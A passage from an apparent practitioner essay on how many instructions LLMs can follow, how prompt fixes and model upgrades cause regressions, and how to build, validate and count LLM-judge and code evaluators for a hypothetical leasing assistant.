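*How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) tested much longer lists with a benchmark called IFScale. Twenty models each had to write a business report that included a list of exact words, such as "accountability", with each word counted as one instruction. The lists ran from 10 words to 500 in steps of 10, with five runs at each length. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. Reasoning models such as o3 were almost perfect up to about 100 to 250 words and then got worse. GPT-4.1 declined steadily as the lists grew, and GPT-4o's performance dropped early.

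Those limits are out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun in which newer models included all 500 words. Arize, which sells tools for evaluating AI products, had to enlarge the vocabulary to 10,000 words to find where they failed. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to omit words when the list reached about 750. GPT-5.5 still included 99% of the words on a list of 5,000.

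This doesn't mean a team can put 5,000 rules in a prompt. Including 99% of 5,000 words still leaves out 50. Keywords are also among the easiest instructions to follow, since including one rarely makes it much harder to include another.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and 12 constraints that code could check, such as an exact number of paragraphs, a forbidden letter, or sentences of increasing length. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven constraints it met all of them less than half the time. Twelve of the models dropped below half with three constraints or fewer.

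Few products need sentences of increasing length. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) used more ordinary rules for a short essay. Five set the length, number of paragraphs, first word and closing sentence, and banned exclamation marks. The rest named words to include or avoid. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule.

| Rules in the prompt | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
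|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94% | 92% | 85% |
| 20 | 75% | 83% | 59% |
| 40 | 24% | 31% | 12% |
| 80 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The number of instructions a model can follow depends on the kind of instruction and on how strictly you count. The 2026 models can keep track of hundreds or thousands of simple items. But when every rule has to hold in the same answer, they start to fail somewhere between a handful and a few dozen rules.

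Conversations alone don't seem to make this much worse. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spread one to three format constraints over conversations of four to ten user turns. The best of 14 models met all the constraints in only 48.4% of tasks, although a strong model had solved each task at least once during the benchmark's construction. The difficulty was in meeting several constraints at once rather than remembering them, since longer conversations had no detectable effect and models broke early constraints no more often than recent ones.

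It may help to tie each instruction to the situation it's for. In *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026), models drafted documents under as many as 80 constraints. When each constraint applied to one named section, GPT-5.5 averaged 0.96 out of 1. When the constraints applied to the whole document, no model scored above 0.85, even with far fewer constraints. The two sets of tasks aren't strictly comparable, but the precaution is easy to take. For the leasing assistant, "use plain text in text messages" is probably a safer addition than "never use web formatting".

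### Multiplying small failure rates

Even a very reliable model will often break at least one rule in a long list. If it follows each of k instructions with probability p, independently of the others, then:

chance of following all k = p^k

If a model follows each instruction 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will follow all of them in 90% of replies when there are 10 instructions and in 61% when there are 50. To follow all 50 in 90% of replies, it would have to follow each one 99.8% of the time.

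Eliav's results are worse than this formula predicts. Given 10 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 94% of essays, or 99.4% per rule. At that rate, it should have followed every rule in 77% of essays when given 40, but it did so in 24%, or 96.5% per rule. So p fell as the list grew, even though the longer lists had a larger share of easy rules. One likely reason is that the length limit stayed the same while the number of required words went up.

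The assumption that rules fail independently is rough in other ways too. If a model breaks each of 50 rules in 1% of replies, the share of replies that break none could be anywhere from 50%, if no reply breaks more than one rule, to 99%, if the same replies break all 50. Vasileva measured how often pairs of rules failed together and found a mean correlation of 0.07, which is close to independence. The main exceptions were pairs that depend on the same feature of the answer. For example, a reply with the wrong number of sentences fails every rule that involves the sentence count.

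Some instructions obstruct others. In an example from *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (Anand and Chattaraj, 2026), GPT-5-mini was given eight instructions. It followed the one to answer in JSON, a data format, but this broke four others, which required a section heading, a short title, a closing summary line and all-lowercase text, and nothing alerted the user. Of 216 pairs of instructions that a model could in principle satisfy together, about 12% failed significantly more often than the instructions' separate rates predicted.

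Anand and Chattaraj also had a language model rewrite long lists of instructions by grouping related ones, merging duplicates and stating which take priority when they conflict. The share of instructions that GPT-5-mini followed rose by 11 percentage points, but the rewriting made no clear difference for the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6. Tidying a crowded prompt is therefore most worth trying with a small, cheap model.

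The formula also treats all instructions as equally hard. Arbuzov and colleagues object to the same simplification in a formula for errors in long outputs, because those errors concentrate in a few difficult places. Failures to follow a prompt may also concentrate in a few instructions. Suppose a model always follows 45 of 50 rules and follows each of the other five 90% of the time. The average is still 99%, and the chance of following all 50 is 59%, about the same as before, but the team has only five rules to watch. If most prompts are like this, a long prompt is compatible with Shankar's small number of judges.

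Many of a product's rules also don't apply in a given conversation. For example, the rules on booking tours don't apply when a tenant reports a leak. Goldstein and colleagues estimated how much a section's score dropped when they added constraints elsewhere in the document. With each step up in constraint density, the score fell by about 1.5% for GPT-5.5 and 5.5% for the much weaker GPT-5 nano. Rules that don't apply therefore seem to do only a little harm with a strong model.

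A prompt fix can cause as many failures as it removes, even if it only slightly affects each of the other instructions. Suppose a new instruction removes a failure that occurred in 5% of conversations, but makes the assistant 0.1 percentage points less likely to follow each of 50 other instructions. Up to 5% of conversations now contain a new failure. The team sees the original problem disappear, but none of the other 50 failure rates has risen enough for an evaluator to notice.

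### The word limits in Claude Code

An instruction about the form of a response can also make its content worse. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reviews an experiment in which a format requirement cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic problems from 93% to 27%. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a milder case in Claude Code.

Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length. Before releasing it, Anthropic added word limits to Claude Code's system prompt, allowing up to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in final responses unless the task needed more detail. Staff tested the change for several weeks and found no regressions in the evaluations they ran. Anthropic released the change with the model on 16 April 2026.

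Anthropic was already investigating complaints, dating back to early March, that Claude Code had got worse. Its engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations than before to see what each line did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the limits on 20 April and concluded that, combined with other prompt changes, they had hurt coding quality.

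The word limits can't explain most of the complaints, because they were in place for only four days. Anthropic traced the earlier problems to a lower default setting for how hard the model reasons and to a bug that kept deleting its previous reasoning. A 3% drop on one evaluation out of many could be chance, though that's less likely when two models show it. It's not certain why shorter messages would lead to worse code, but Anthropic says Opus 4.7's wordiness makes it smarter on hard problems, so the limits may have cut some useful working.

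An evaluator for excessive length, the original failure, would presumably have shown that the fix worked. To notice the side effect, Anthropic needed to test something it didn't intend to change. A team therefore needs a general test of whether the product still does its job, in addition to a check for each failure it fixes.

That test has to be large to detect a drop as small as this one. Suppose an agent completes about 70% of its tasks. If a team compares two prompts on separate samples of 100 tasks, chance alone will typically move the difference by six or seven percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a three-point drop, the team needs roughly 3,800 runs of each prompt. Running both prompts on the same tasks lowers that number, but only to a few hundred at best. Most product teams couldn't have caught this drop with their existing eval sets.

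Anthropic promised to run a broad suite of evals on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, keep testing the effect of individual lines, and release risky changes gradually. Gradual release is the most practical of these for a small company because it limits the damage from side effects that no test detects.

### When the model changes

A prompt that works with one model may work less well with the next. Goldstein and colleagues gave the same prompts to several models from the same companies. On constraints that applied to a whole document, GPT-5.5 scored 0.71 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.66. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.72 and Claude Fable 5 scored 0.65. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.03, so the difference between the Claude models is more convincing than the difference between the GPT models.

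A year earlier, Jaroslawicz and colleagues also found newer models doing worse than an older one. With 500 keywords to include, Claude 3.7 Sonnet included 52.7%, while the newer Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 included 44.6% and 42.9%. Arize's rerun shows a strong long-term improvement, but a team that switches from one particular model to another can still get worse results. Ai2, the research institute behind the IFBench benchmark, observes that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of progress elsewhere. A model's reputation for intelligence is therefore a poor guide to whether it will follow an existing prompt.

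The best place for instructions depends on the model. Eliav found that moving 160 rules from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's compliance by 6.6 percentage points and lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7.

These benchmark results all show that an upgrade can lower compliance, but they don't measure how often it brings back a failure that a product team had fixed. The closest figure comes from Yang and colleagues, whose results imply that roughly 3% of comparisons for stated requirements showed a drop of more than 20% after a model update. At that rate, a prompt with 30 requirements would have about one serious regression per update, though the figure comes from old models.

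Old fixes can also become unnecessary or even harmful. The developer Simon Willison reported in July 2026 that Claude Code's system prompt had recently shrunk by 80%. According to his notes, adding examples is no longer good practice with models such as Fable 5, and lists of things not to do can make results worse. The notes include no measurements, but they suggest that a team should delete instructions as well as add them when it upgrades to a new model. To delete them safely, the team needs a way to tell which old failures return when an instruction is removed.

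### Whether to keep a check on a fixed failure

A regression test fails if a bug comes back after a fix. On the podcast, Shankar treated such tests as optional for LLM products, because a team can't write an eval for everything.

Her answer makes sense for LLM judges, which she and Rachitsky had just been discussing, because building and maintaining a judge for a failure that no longer occurs is a lot of work for a small chance of benefit. That reasoning is weaker when a few lines of code can detect the failure. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar themselves recommend adding confirmed failures to the eval set, and point out that evals can catch problems that return after a fix.

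If code can't detect the failure, the team can store a few of the conversations that used to go wrong, rerun them after a change, and read the replies. This takes minutes and needs no judge. If a failure used to occur in 40% of the situations where it could, and a prompt change brings it back at the same rate, five stored examples have a 92% chance of showing it at least once. If it returns at only 5%, the chance is 23%. A few examples will therefore usually catch the loss of a whole fix, such as when somebody deletes the line from the prompt or a new model doesn't follow it, but will probably miss a slight decline.

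Even regression checks that are easy to write create work later, because they can fail when nothing is newly wrong. If the assistant passes each of 30 checks 99% of the time, at least one will fail in about 26% of runs. A team that treats every failure as an emergency will soon start ignoring them, so it should rerun a failed check a few times before investigating. If some checks always pass, Husain and Shankar also advise running them less often or retiring them, starting with the expensive ones.

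Shankar's advice to skip the check is right when the failure was a minor annoyance, detecting it takes judgement, and the team rarely changes its prompt or model. A regression check is worth having when several people edit the prompt, when the product is about to move to a new model, or when one recurrence could do serious harm, as with the unlawful answer about families with children. A team should keep checking for that answer even if the check has passed for six months.

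Code checks for fixed failures can raise the number of evaluators without adding judges. The hypothetical leasing assistant had 12 evaluators, including five judges, but none covered the six failure modes its team had fixed. If code can detect four of those six, adding a check for each of the four would bring the total to 16 evaluators, still including five judges.

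## Choosing and checking evaluators for the failures that remain

Once a team has made the easy fixes, a shorter list of recurring failures remains. For each one, the team can write a code-based check, build an LLM judge, or keep reading traces by hand.

If a rule can decide whether the failure occurred, the team should write code. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar describe an assistant that manages contacts. To test whether it creates a contact when asked, a team gives it someone's details and queries the database for exactly one matching record. This test needs no human labels, and a check with a single rule may need only a few examples that should pass and a few that should fail. Code can sometimes handle part of a harder failure. Deciding whether the leasing assistant promised a tenant a follow-up takes judgement, but code can look up whether anyone scheduled one.

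Husain and Shankar recommend an LLM judge for a failure that needs judgement and persists after prompt fixes, but only if the team will work on that failure repeatedly. Otherwise the judge isn't worth the effort, and the team can label 100 conversations by hand, record the failure rate and move on. If a failure is still hypothetical, they advise triggering it at least once before building an evaluator for it.

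### What a judge costs

hamel.dev recommends 100 to 200 labelled examples for each failure mode that gets a judge, and warns that judges need weekly maintenance. The table assumes 150 labels per judge. The two minutes per label and the weekly hour of upkeep per judge are guesses.

| | 5 judges | 20 judges |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 750 | 3,000 |
| Time to label them | 25 hours | 100 hours |
| Upkeep over a year | 260 hours | 1,040 hours |

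If the guesses are about right, upkeep takes far more time than labelling. Five judges take five to six hours a week, which a small team can manage, but twenty take more than half of one person's working year.

Labels from error analysis can supply some of the 150, but few of the failures. Husain and Shankar want 30 to 50 failures, and as many passes, in each of two sets of examples, so a judge needs at least 60 failures. The usual 100 traces contain about five examples of a failure that occurs in 5% of conversations. Finding 60 by reading at random would take about 1,200 conversations, so teams have to search for likely failures instead.

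In *Product Evals in Three Simple Steps*, Yan (2025) asks for 50 to 100 failures among at least 200 labels, and gets extra failures by running the task on a weaker model. Yan distrusts failures that a strong model writes on request, because they tend to be too exaggerated or too subtle. A weaker model's mistakes are natural, but they may be cruder than the product's own, so a judge tested mainly on them could seem more accurate than it is.

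Passing conversations are easier to reuse than failing ones. If 20 judges shared the same 75, the team would need 1,575 conversations instead of 3,000. An expert would still have to check each shared conversation against all 20 definitions. Some shared conversations would also be too easy for some judges, since one that never needed a handoff is a poor test of the handoff judge.

### Ranking ten failures

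Suppose the leasing assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and ten remaining failure modes. The table ranks them by the value of each hour spent on an evaluator:

value per hour = failures a month × harm of each × uncertainty / hours a month

Uncertainty is the team's guess at the chance that a check will reveal something the team would otherwise have missed that month, such as a fix that has stopped working. The formula assumes the team can prevent all the harm it learns about, so it overstates the value of every evaluator. A code-based check takes one hour a month. A judge takes six hours, which covers weekly upkeep and a share of the roughly 20 hours needed to build it. All the figures are invented.

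| Failure mode | Failures a month | Harm of each | Uncertainty | Evaluator | Value per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets tour bookings wrong | 100 | $20 | 0.3 | Code, 1 hour | $600 |
| Doesn't hand over to a human | 200 | $20 | 0.4 | Judge, 6 hours | $267 |
| Doesn't follow up as promised | 150 | $15 | 0.4 | Judge, 6 hours | $150 |
| Speaks during a call transfer | 100 | $5 | 0.3 | Code, 1 hour | $150 |
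| Ignores a stated requirement | 200 | $10 | 0.4 | Judge, 6 hours | $133 |
| Offers a service that doesn't exist | 50 | $30 | 0.5 | Judge, 6 hours | $125 |
| Wrong format for the channel | 400 | $1 | 0.3 | Code, 1 hour | $120 |
| Says the building doesn't accept families | 10 | $100 | 0.5 | Judge, 10 hours | $50 |
| Doesn't ask when a request is unclear | 300 | $3 | 0.3 | Judge, 6 hours | $45 |
| Sounds curt | 500 | $1 | 0.2 | Judge, 6 hours | $17 |

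If an hour of the team's time is worth $100, the team builds evaluators for the failures ranked down to and including "wrong format for the channel". That makes seven evaluators, four of which are judges. Curtness is the most common failure but ranks last. Bad formatting is nearly as common and does as little harm, but it gets an evaluator because code can detect it. If it needed a judge, the value of its evaluator would drop to $20 per hour of the team's time.

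The $100 for turning away a family covers only the lost tenant. Suppose a lawyer tells the team that each case also carries a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $50,000 claim. This adds $500 to the expected harm per case and raises the value of the judge from $50 to $300 an hour. The judge still takes ten hours a month because examples are rare, but the failure moves from eighth place to second, and the team now builds five judges.

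The line also depends on how much the team values its time. With the lawyer's figure included, a team that values an hour at $140 would build three judges, and one that values it at $40 would build six.

### Checking a judge against a person

To compare a judge with a person, Husain and Shankar split the labelled examples into three sets. Between 10% and 20% can go into the judge's prompt as examples. Another 40% to 45% form a development set, which the team uses to find disagreements and improve the prompt. The rest form a test set, which nobody looks at until the judge is finished.

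The test set has to be separate because a judge, like a prompt fix, can fit the examples used to develop it and still do poorly on new conversations.

Raw agreement is a misleading score. If a failure occurs in 10% of conversations, a judge that always passes agrees with the expert 90% of the time and never catches anything. Two other measures avoid this problem:

- Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the judge flags.
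- Specificity is the share of sound outputs that the judge passes.

The judge that always passes has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero.

*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes two judges that Meta compared on 1,000 examples, 83 of which were violations. The first judge missed 20 violations and raised 133 false alarms, while the second missed 36 and raised 69. The second had higher raw accuracy, 90% to 85%, even though it missed more violations. Collot and colleagues prefer balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, on which the first judge scored higher, 81% to 75%.

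Balanced accuracy suits their aim of comparing how often different models misbehave, but a product team might choose differently. The more sensitive judge catches 16 more violations but raises 64 more false alarms, so it's the better choice only if missing a violation is worse than having to review four sound outputs. Missing a false statement about housing law is easily worse than that, but missing a curt reply probably isn't.

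Both measures are also imprecise with test sets this small. A judge that catches 36 of 40 failures has a measured sensitivity of 90%, but the true value could plausibly be from 77% to 96%. The human labels have errors too. Yan reports that annotators can miss as many as half of the defects when they get tired after hundreds of examples, and suggests comparing judges with human performance instead of perfection. This is sensible, but you can't show that a judge beats an expert using only that expert's labels, because every disagreement counts against the judge.

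### Correcting the failure rate

The share of conversations that a judge flags isn't the share that failed, because the judge misses some failures and flags some sound outputs. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, correct for both with a formula that epidemiologists have long used for imperfect medical tests. For failures, it becomes:

true failure rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

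Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 12% of conversations. The estimated true failure rate is (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.07 / 0.85, or about 8.2%. In 1,000 conversations, about 82 are real failures, and the judge catches about 74 of them. It also flags about 46 of the 918 sound conversations, for a total of 120 flags. More than a third of its flags are false alarms, even though it's a fairly good judge.

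Lee and colleagues also give a confidence interval that allows for errors in the measured sensitivity and specificity. If the team measured them on 50 failures and 50 passes, the interval for the true rate in this example would run from 0% to about 14%. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from the specificity, because most conversations are sound and a small error in the false alarm rate affects all of them. With 500 labelled passes and the same 50 failures, the interval narrows to about 5% to 12%.

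The usual 100 to 200 labels are therefore enough to tell whether a judge is any good, but often too few to measure the rate of an uncommon failure. The extra labels can come from outputs that pass, which are easy to find.

Researchers use the correction in practice. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to decide whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. On 164 labelled pairs, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968. The researchers used these figures to correct its results on 65,704 pairs, assuming its error rates were the same throughout.

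That assumption can fail badly when the product changes. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions. The formula's denominator, sensitivity plus specificity minus one, was 0.38 for one model and 0.09 for the other. When the denominator is that close to zero, tiny measurement errors produce huge errors in the estimate. In one of the two subjects Fiedler studied in detail, reusing one model's error rates for the other produced a confident result in the wrong direction. A team that switches models should therefore label a fresh batch of outputs before it compares failure rates.

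### False alarms add up

Suppose each judge wrongly flags 5% of sound outputs, and the judges make their mistakes independently. With k judges:

chance that a sound output gets at least one flag = 1 − 0.95^k

With five judges the chance is 23%, and with 20 it is 64%. This affects teams that follow a suggestion on hamel.dev to report a "pass all" rate, the share of examples that pass every check. With 20 such judges, a flawless product would have a pass-all rate of 36%, and each new judge would lower the rate further even if the product stayed the same.

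To keep the chance at 23% with 20 judges, each judge could wrongly flag only about 1.3% of sound outputs. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence takes about 235 sound outputs with no false alarms. A team with many judges therefore needs more accurate judges and more labels for each one, and the total number of labels grows faster than the number of judges.

Judges' mistakes are probably somewhat correlated. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured a halo effect in essay scoring, where a judge's score on one criterion partly carries over to the others. After allowing for the essays' real quality, the average correlation between criteria was 0.26. If false alarms were correlated to that degree, a simple statistical model gives about a 20% chance of at least one false alarm with five judges and 47% with 20. Product judges that return pass or fail in separate calls may behave differently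 from essay scorers, but false alarms are common either way.

### One judge per failure, or one for all

Husain and Shankar advise against replacing 20 judges with one prompt that covers all 20 failure modes. Yan calls a judge that assesses five to ten qualities at once a "God Evaluator" and has never seen one work well. The experimental evidence is more mixed.

*Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) compared judges that assessed each criterion in a separate call with the same judges assessing all criteria together. On medical conversations with up to ten criteria each, 89% of Qwen3-32B's individual verdicts were the same both ways, but only 36% of conversations had no changed verdicts. Random variation explains little of the difference, since repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time. On a different dataset, the differences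 grew as the researchers added criteria.

The other criteria in a prompt affect a judge's verdicts, but this study doesn't show that judging each criterion separately is more accurate. Qwen3-32B agreed with GPT-4.1's reference verdicts 83.0% of the time when it judged criteria separately and 81.5% when it judged them together. Two smaller models agreed slightly more often when they judged the criteria together.

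*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) provides a better test, with newer models and human labels. Three low-cost judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek each gave about 5,000 verdicts on nine sets of material, including essays, chatbot replies and chemistry answers. The two methods were practically equal in accuracy in 16 of the 27 comparisons, and another seven were inconclusive. Judging everything together was clearly more accurate in two, both on learners' essays, and clearly less accurate in the other two.

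Separate judging needed 4.9 times as many requests but cost only 1.2 to 1.8 times as much, mainly because much of a judge's output is reasoning and explanation for each criterion, whichever method the team uses.

So neither accuracy nor cost settles the choice. The combined judges in both studies still returned a separate verdict for each criterion. A judge that returns one verdict for ten possible failures is worse, because nobody can tell from a "fail" what to fix. Separate judges are also easier to maintain. A team can give each one only the part of the trace it needs, and can add a new judge without changing the verdicts of the others, whereas adding a criterion to a combined prompt means rechecking all the old ones.

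Combining 20 failure modes in one prompt also leaves about as much to validate as using 20 separate judges. Each failure mode still needs its own labels and its own measurements of sensitivity and specificity, and each verdict can still be a false alarm.

### When judges become cheap

Judges have become much cheaper to run. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested two "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. One was Jev, from the company TypeSafe. The LLM judges cost 16 to 357 times as much, and the decision models were significantly less accurate in at most six of 27 comparisons.

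All 5,003 verdicts cost six cents with Jev, $1.84 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and $20.59 with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. At those rates, 20 judges checking 1,000 conversations a day would cost about 25 cents, $7 or $82 a day. Judging long agent traces would cost more, but for many products the running cost is already a weak reason not to have 20 judges.

A cheap judge still needs as many labels as an expensive one. Husain and Shankar tell teams to validate Jev in the same way as any other judge. *Autorubric* (2026) found that a judge that cost a fifth or a sixth as much as an expensive one ranked whole systems in the same order. But the paper warns that inexpensive judges may not be good enough for analysing individual criteria, which product teams need to do.

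A second judge can't replace the human labels either. On criteria with graded levels, when Jev was most confident and wrong, the LLM judges gave the same wrong answer 96% of the time. Independent mistakes would have matched about half the time.

Coding agents could save more, because they reduce the hours needed to build an evaluator. Zhou, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation*, had Claude Code write evaluations for 20 AI agents. When it planned the evaluation before writing the code, without special guidance, it averaged 12 metrics per agent. Only 30% of its evaluations ran and gave meaningful results the first time. Many also counted keywords where they needed judgement. One scored travel itineraries by looking for action verbs, so "the museum was closed" earned as much credit as a detailed plan for a visit.

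The same system produced far fewer metrics when it was given written instructions, templates and up-to-date documentation, and 65% of its evaluations worked the first time. Current agents would very likely do better, because the system used Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is now well over a year old, and most of the remaining failures came from one software setting. But Zhou and colleagues counted an evaluation as working if it ran on real data and gave informative results. They didn't check whether its verdicts matched human labels, so even a 100% success rate wouldn't mean that the judges were right.

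The instructions that Husain and Shankar (2026) released in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents* also help an agent write a judge's prompt, split the labelled data, measure sensitivity and specificity, and correct the failure rate. An agent can therefore do most of the work, but a person still has to decide what counts as a failure. On hamel.dev, Husain and Shankar still tell teams to check by hand every label used to validate a judge.

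In the invented ranking, suppose agents cut the hours each judge takes by two thirds. With the lawyer's estimate included and an hour still worth $100, the team would add a judge for unclear requests, now worth $135 an hour, but not one for curtness, at $50. The number of judges would rise only from five to six, because few failures had been below $100 an hour. A team with 30 failures below that value could end up with far more judges, and would then have to deal with their false alarms.

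## How much a small set of evaluators covers

A team can measure coverage and redundancy by comparing its evaluators' verdicts with what people say about the same conversations. Coverage is the share of the problems people notice that the evaluators also detect. Redundancy is the share of the evaluators' verdicts that match nothing anyone mentioned.

### Measuring coverage in one product

1. Collect complaints about fresh conversations that nobody used to build the evaluators. The complaints can come from users or from an expert who reads random traces. If one complaint mentions two problems, split it.
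2. Run every evaluator on the same conversations.
3. For each complaint, check whether an evaluator flagged that problem. A flag for a different problem in the same conversation doesn't count.
4. Divide the matched complaints by all complaints to get coverage. Divide the unmatched flags by all flags to get redundancy.
5. Start with the evaluator that matches the most complaints, then keep adding the one that matches the most of the remaining complaints, and record the coverage each time.

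Suppose a property manager reads 100 new conversations with the leasing assistant and records 50 complaints. The team then runs the seven evaluators that initially placed above the cutoff in its hypothetical ranking.

| Evaluator added | New complaints matched | Coverage so far |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't hand over to a human | 14 | 28% |
| Doesn't follow up as promised | 8 | 44% |
| Gets tour bookings wrong | 6 | 56% |
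| Ignores a stated requirement | 5 | 66% |
| Wrong format for the channel | 3 | 72% |
| Offers a service that doesn't exist | 2 | 76% |
| Speaks during a call transfer | 1 | 78% |

Four evaluators cover two thirds of the complaints, and the other three add 12 percentage points. Because the sample has only 50 complaints, the true coverage of all seven could plausibly be from 65% to 87%.

The team may need fewer than 11 new evaluators to address the 11 unmatched complaints. Suppose four are about missed handoffs that the handoff judge failed to flag, three are about curt replies, and four are about problems nobody had seen before. The team can improve its existing judge to catch the missed handoffs. A judge for curtness would add as much coverage as the formatting check did, but the team has already decided that curtness isn't worth a judge. The four new problems are a reason to read more traces.

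If the evaluators raised 60 flags and 39 of them matched a complaint, redundancy is 35% (21 of 60). Some of the 21 unmatched flags will be false alarms, and some will be real failures that the manager didn't mention. The team has to read them to know which.

Coverage is informative only when each evaluator checks for a specific failure, because a single judge that checks whether anything went wrong might match nearly every complaint.

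### Coverage with 4 to 13 metrics

*AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) measured how coverage changes with the number of evaluators, which the paper calls metrics. Its main results come from four benchmarks for AI agents: CoGym (people and agents working together, for example on travel plans), Sotopia (simulated social interactions), and WebArena and WebVoyager (web browsing). In CoGym, the comments came from people who had used the agent. For the other three, the researchers read 100 agent runs per benchmark and wrote one comment on each run, spending less than five minutes on each.

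Their system, AutoLibra, turns these comments into metrics and then tests the metrics against the comments.

1. GPT-4o splits each comment into separate points and links each point to the behaviour it describes. For example, one CoGym user praised a consistent itinerary but complained that the agent froze at the end, which makes one positive point and one negative point.
2. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, groups points about similar behaviour into a set number of metrics. Each metric has a definition and examples of good and bad behaviour.
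3. The same model rates every run as good, bad or not applicable on each metric.
4. GPT-4o matches the points with the ratings. A point counts as covered only if a relevant metric gives the same verdict as the person did.

To choose the number of metrics, AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each. It picks the least redundant set among those within 1% of the highest coverage. It then repeats the search with sets up to two metrics larger or smaller, and usually converges within three rounds.

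Coverage levelled off at about 6 to 10 metrics, depending on the benchmark. The best coverage was 60% on Sotopia and 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager. Zhu and colleagues held back a fifth of the runs, and coverage on those was less than 5% lower. The metrics therefore generalize beyond the comments used to produce them.

The quality of metric definitions can matter as much as the number of metrics. Removing the examples of good and bad behaviour from the definitions reduced coverage by up to 30% on CoGym.

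The coverage figures include praise as well as complaints, so coverage of complaints alone could be higher or lower. They also depend on the models that did the matching. Human reviewers fully agreed with 90% of the matching results they checked, but with only 83% of those from WebVoyager. Matching errors could account for much of the 12% that seemed uncovered there, or the true uncovered share could be larger.

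AutoLibra's redundancy is harder to interpret than its coverage. The researchers also tested two games, where redundancy was between 47% and 71%. But people made only one or two points per run on average, while the system rated up to nine metrics, so many accurate ratings had no comment to match. A product team can avoid part of this problem by counting only failure flags.

### What the uncovered share means

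If a product's evaluators had the same coverage, a team that received 500 complaints a month would have no matching flag for 60 to 200 of them. Scores on every evaluator could improve while the number of these complaints stayed the same or grew. Adding a few more metrics of the same kind probably wouldn't help much, since coverage had already levelled off.

AutoLibra missed some common problems. The WebVoyager paper had attributed 25% of its agent's failures to trouble interpreting what was on the screen. AutoLibra produced no metric for this because it works from the agent's visible behaviour, which doesn't reveal that cause. A leasing team could have a similar gap if its traces contained transcripts of phone calls but no audio. However many evaluators the team built, none could detect that the assistant's voice was hard to understand.

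AutoLibra also missed some rare behaviour. Sotopia scores agents on whether they follow social rules, but AutoLibra found no equivalent metric because such behaviour seldom came up. Coverage does little to reveal gaps like this because it counts every comment equally. If the leasing assistant wrongly turns away families in one conversation in a thousand, adding an evaluator for that failure would barely change the team's coverage.

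A team that stops at six or ten evaluators should keep reading the complaints that match none of them. Reading these complaints takes much less time than building judges for all of them, and it lets the team notice when an uncovered problem becomes common or serious.

### Six criteria per prompt

*PROMPTEVALS* (Vir, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) appears to directly support "four to seven". Its dataset contains 2,087 prompts that developers shared publicly through LangChain, a company that makes tools for building LLM products, and 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs, or about six per prompt. Among the roughly 420 prompts set aside for testing, the median was five criteria. About a quarter of those prompts had seven or more, and about a tenth had ten or more.

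GPT-4o generated the criteria from the text of each prompt. It first proposed criteria based on six kinds of constraint, such as length, format and style. The researchers found that these lists were missing an average of 1.35 criteria per prompt, so they had GPT-4o check for omissions. Finally, it removed criteria that were incorrect, redundant, irrelevant or difficult to check. When the researchers reviewed the final lists for 200 prompts, they added almost no criteria and removed fewer than 0.2 per list.

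The lists therefore seem to summarize the prompts' requirements well. They are weak evidence of how many evaluators a product needs, mainly because they count requirements, and nobody checked which ones the models failed to meet. For example, one prompt requires up to five highlights from a financial table, in a professional tone. Both requirements count as criteria even if the model always meets them, and Yang and colleagues found that models nearly always met a requirement when it was the only one stated. The lists also omit failures that the prompts don't address.

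The criteria also include many that code can check, such as the limit of five highlights, whereas Shankar was counting judges. Removing criteria that were difficult to check may have dropped some that need a judge.

One product may also use many prompts. If the leasing assistant had separate prompts for chat, phone calls and sorting leads, six criteria for each would make 18, though some would probably overlap. The prompts in the dataset are short, with a median of 191 tokens (roughly 150 words), so a long product prompt would probably produce more criteria.

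The average of six also depends on the model and the procedure. For the same test prompts, GPT-4o listed an average of 7.6 criteria when it worked in one step, and a small Llama 3 model listed 28.2, many of them redundant. Shankar is one of the paper's authors, so the dataset may have influenced her answer on the podcast, but she didn't cite it there.

### Two assertions or nineteen

*SPADE*, an earlier tool that Shankar worked on, starts from the history of a prompt, which is closer to observed failures. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) reasoned that this history is a rough record of the prompt's failures, because developers often add an instruction when they have just seen an output go wrong. In their example, the developer of a film recommender adds "Don't reference race in your answer" after seeing an output that did.

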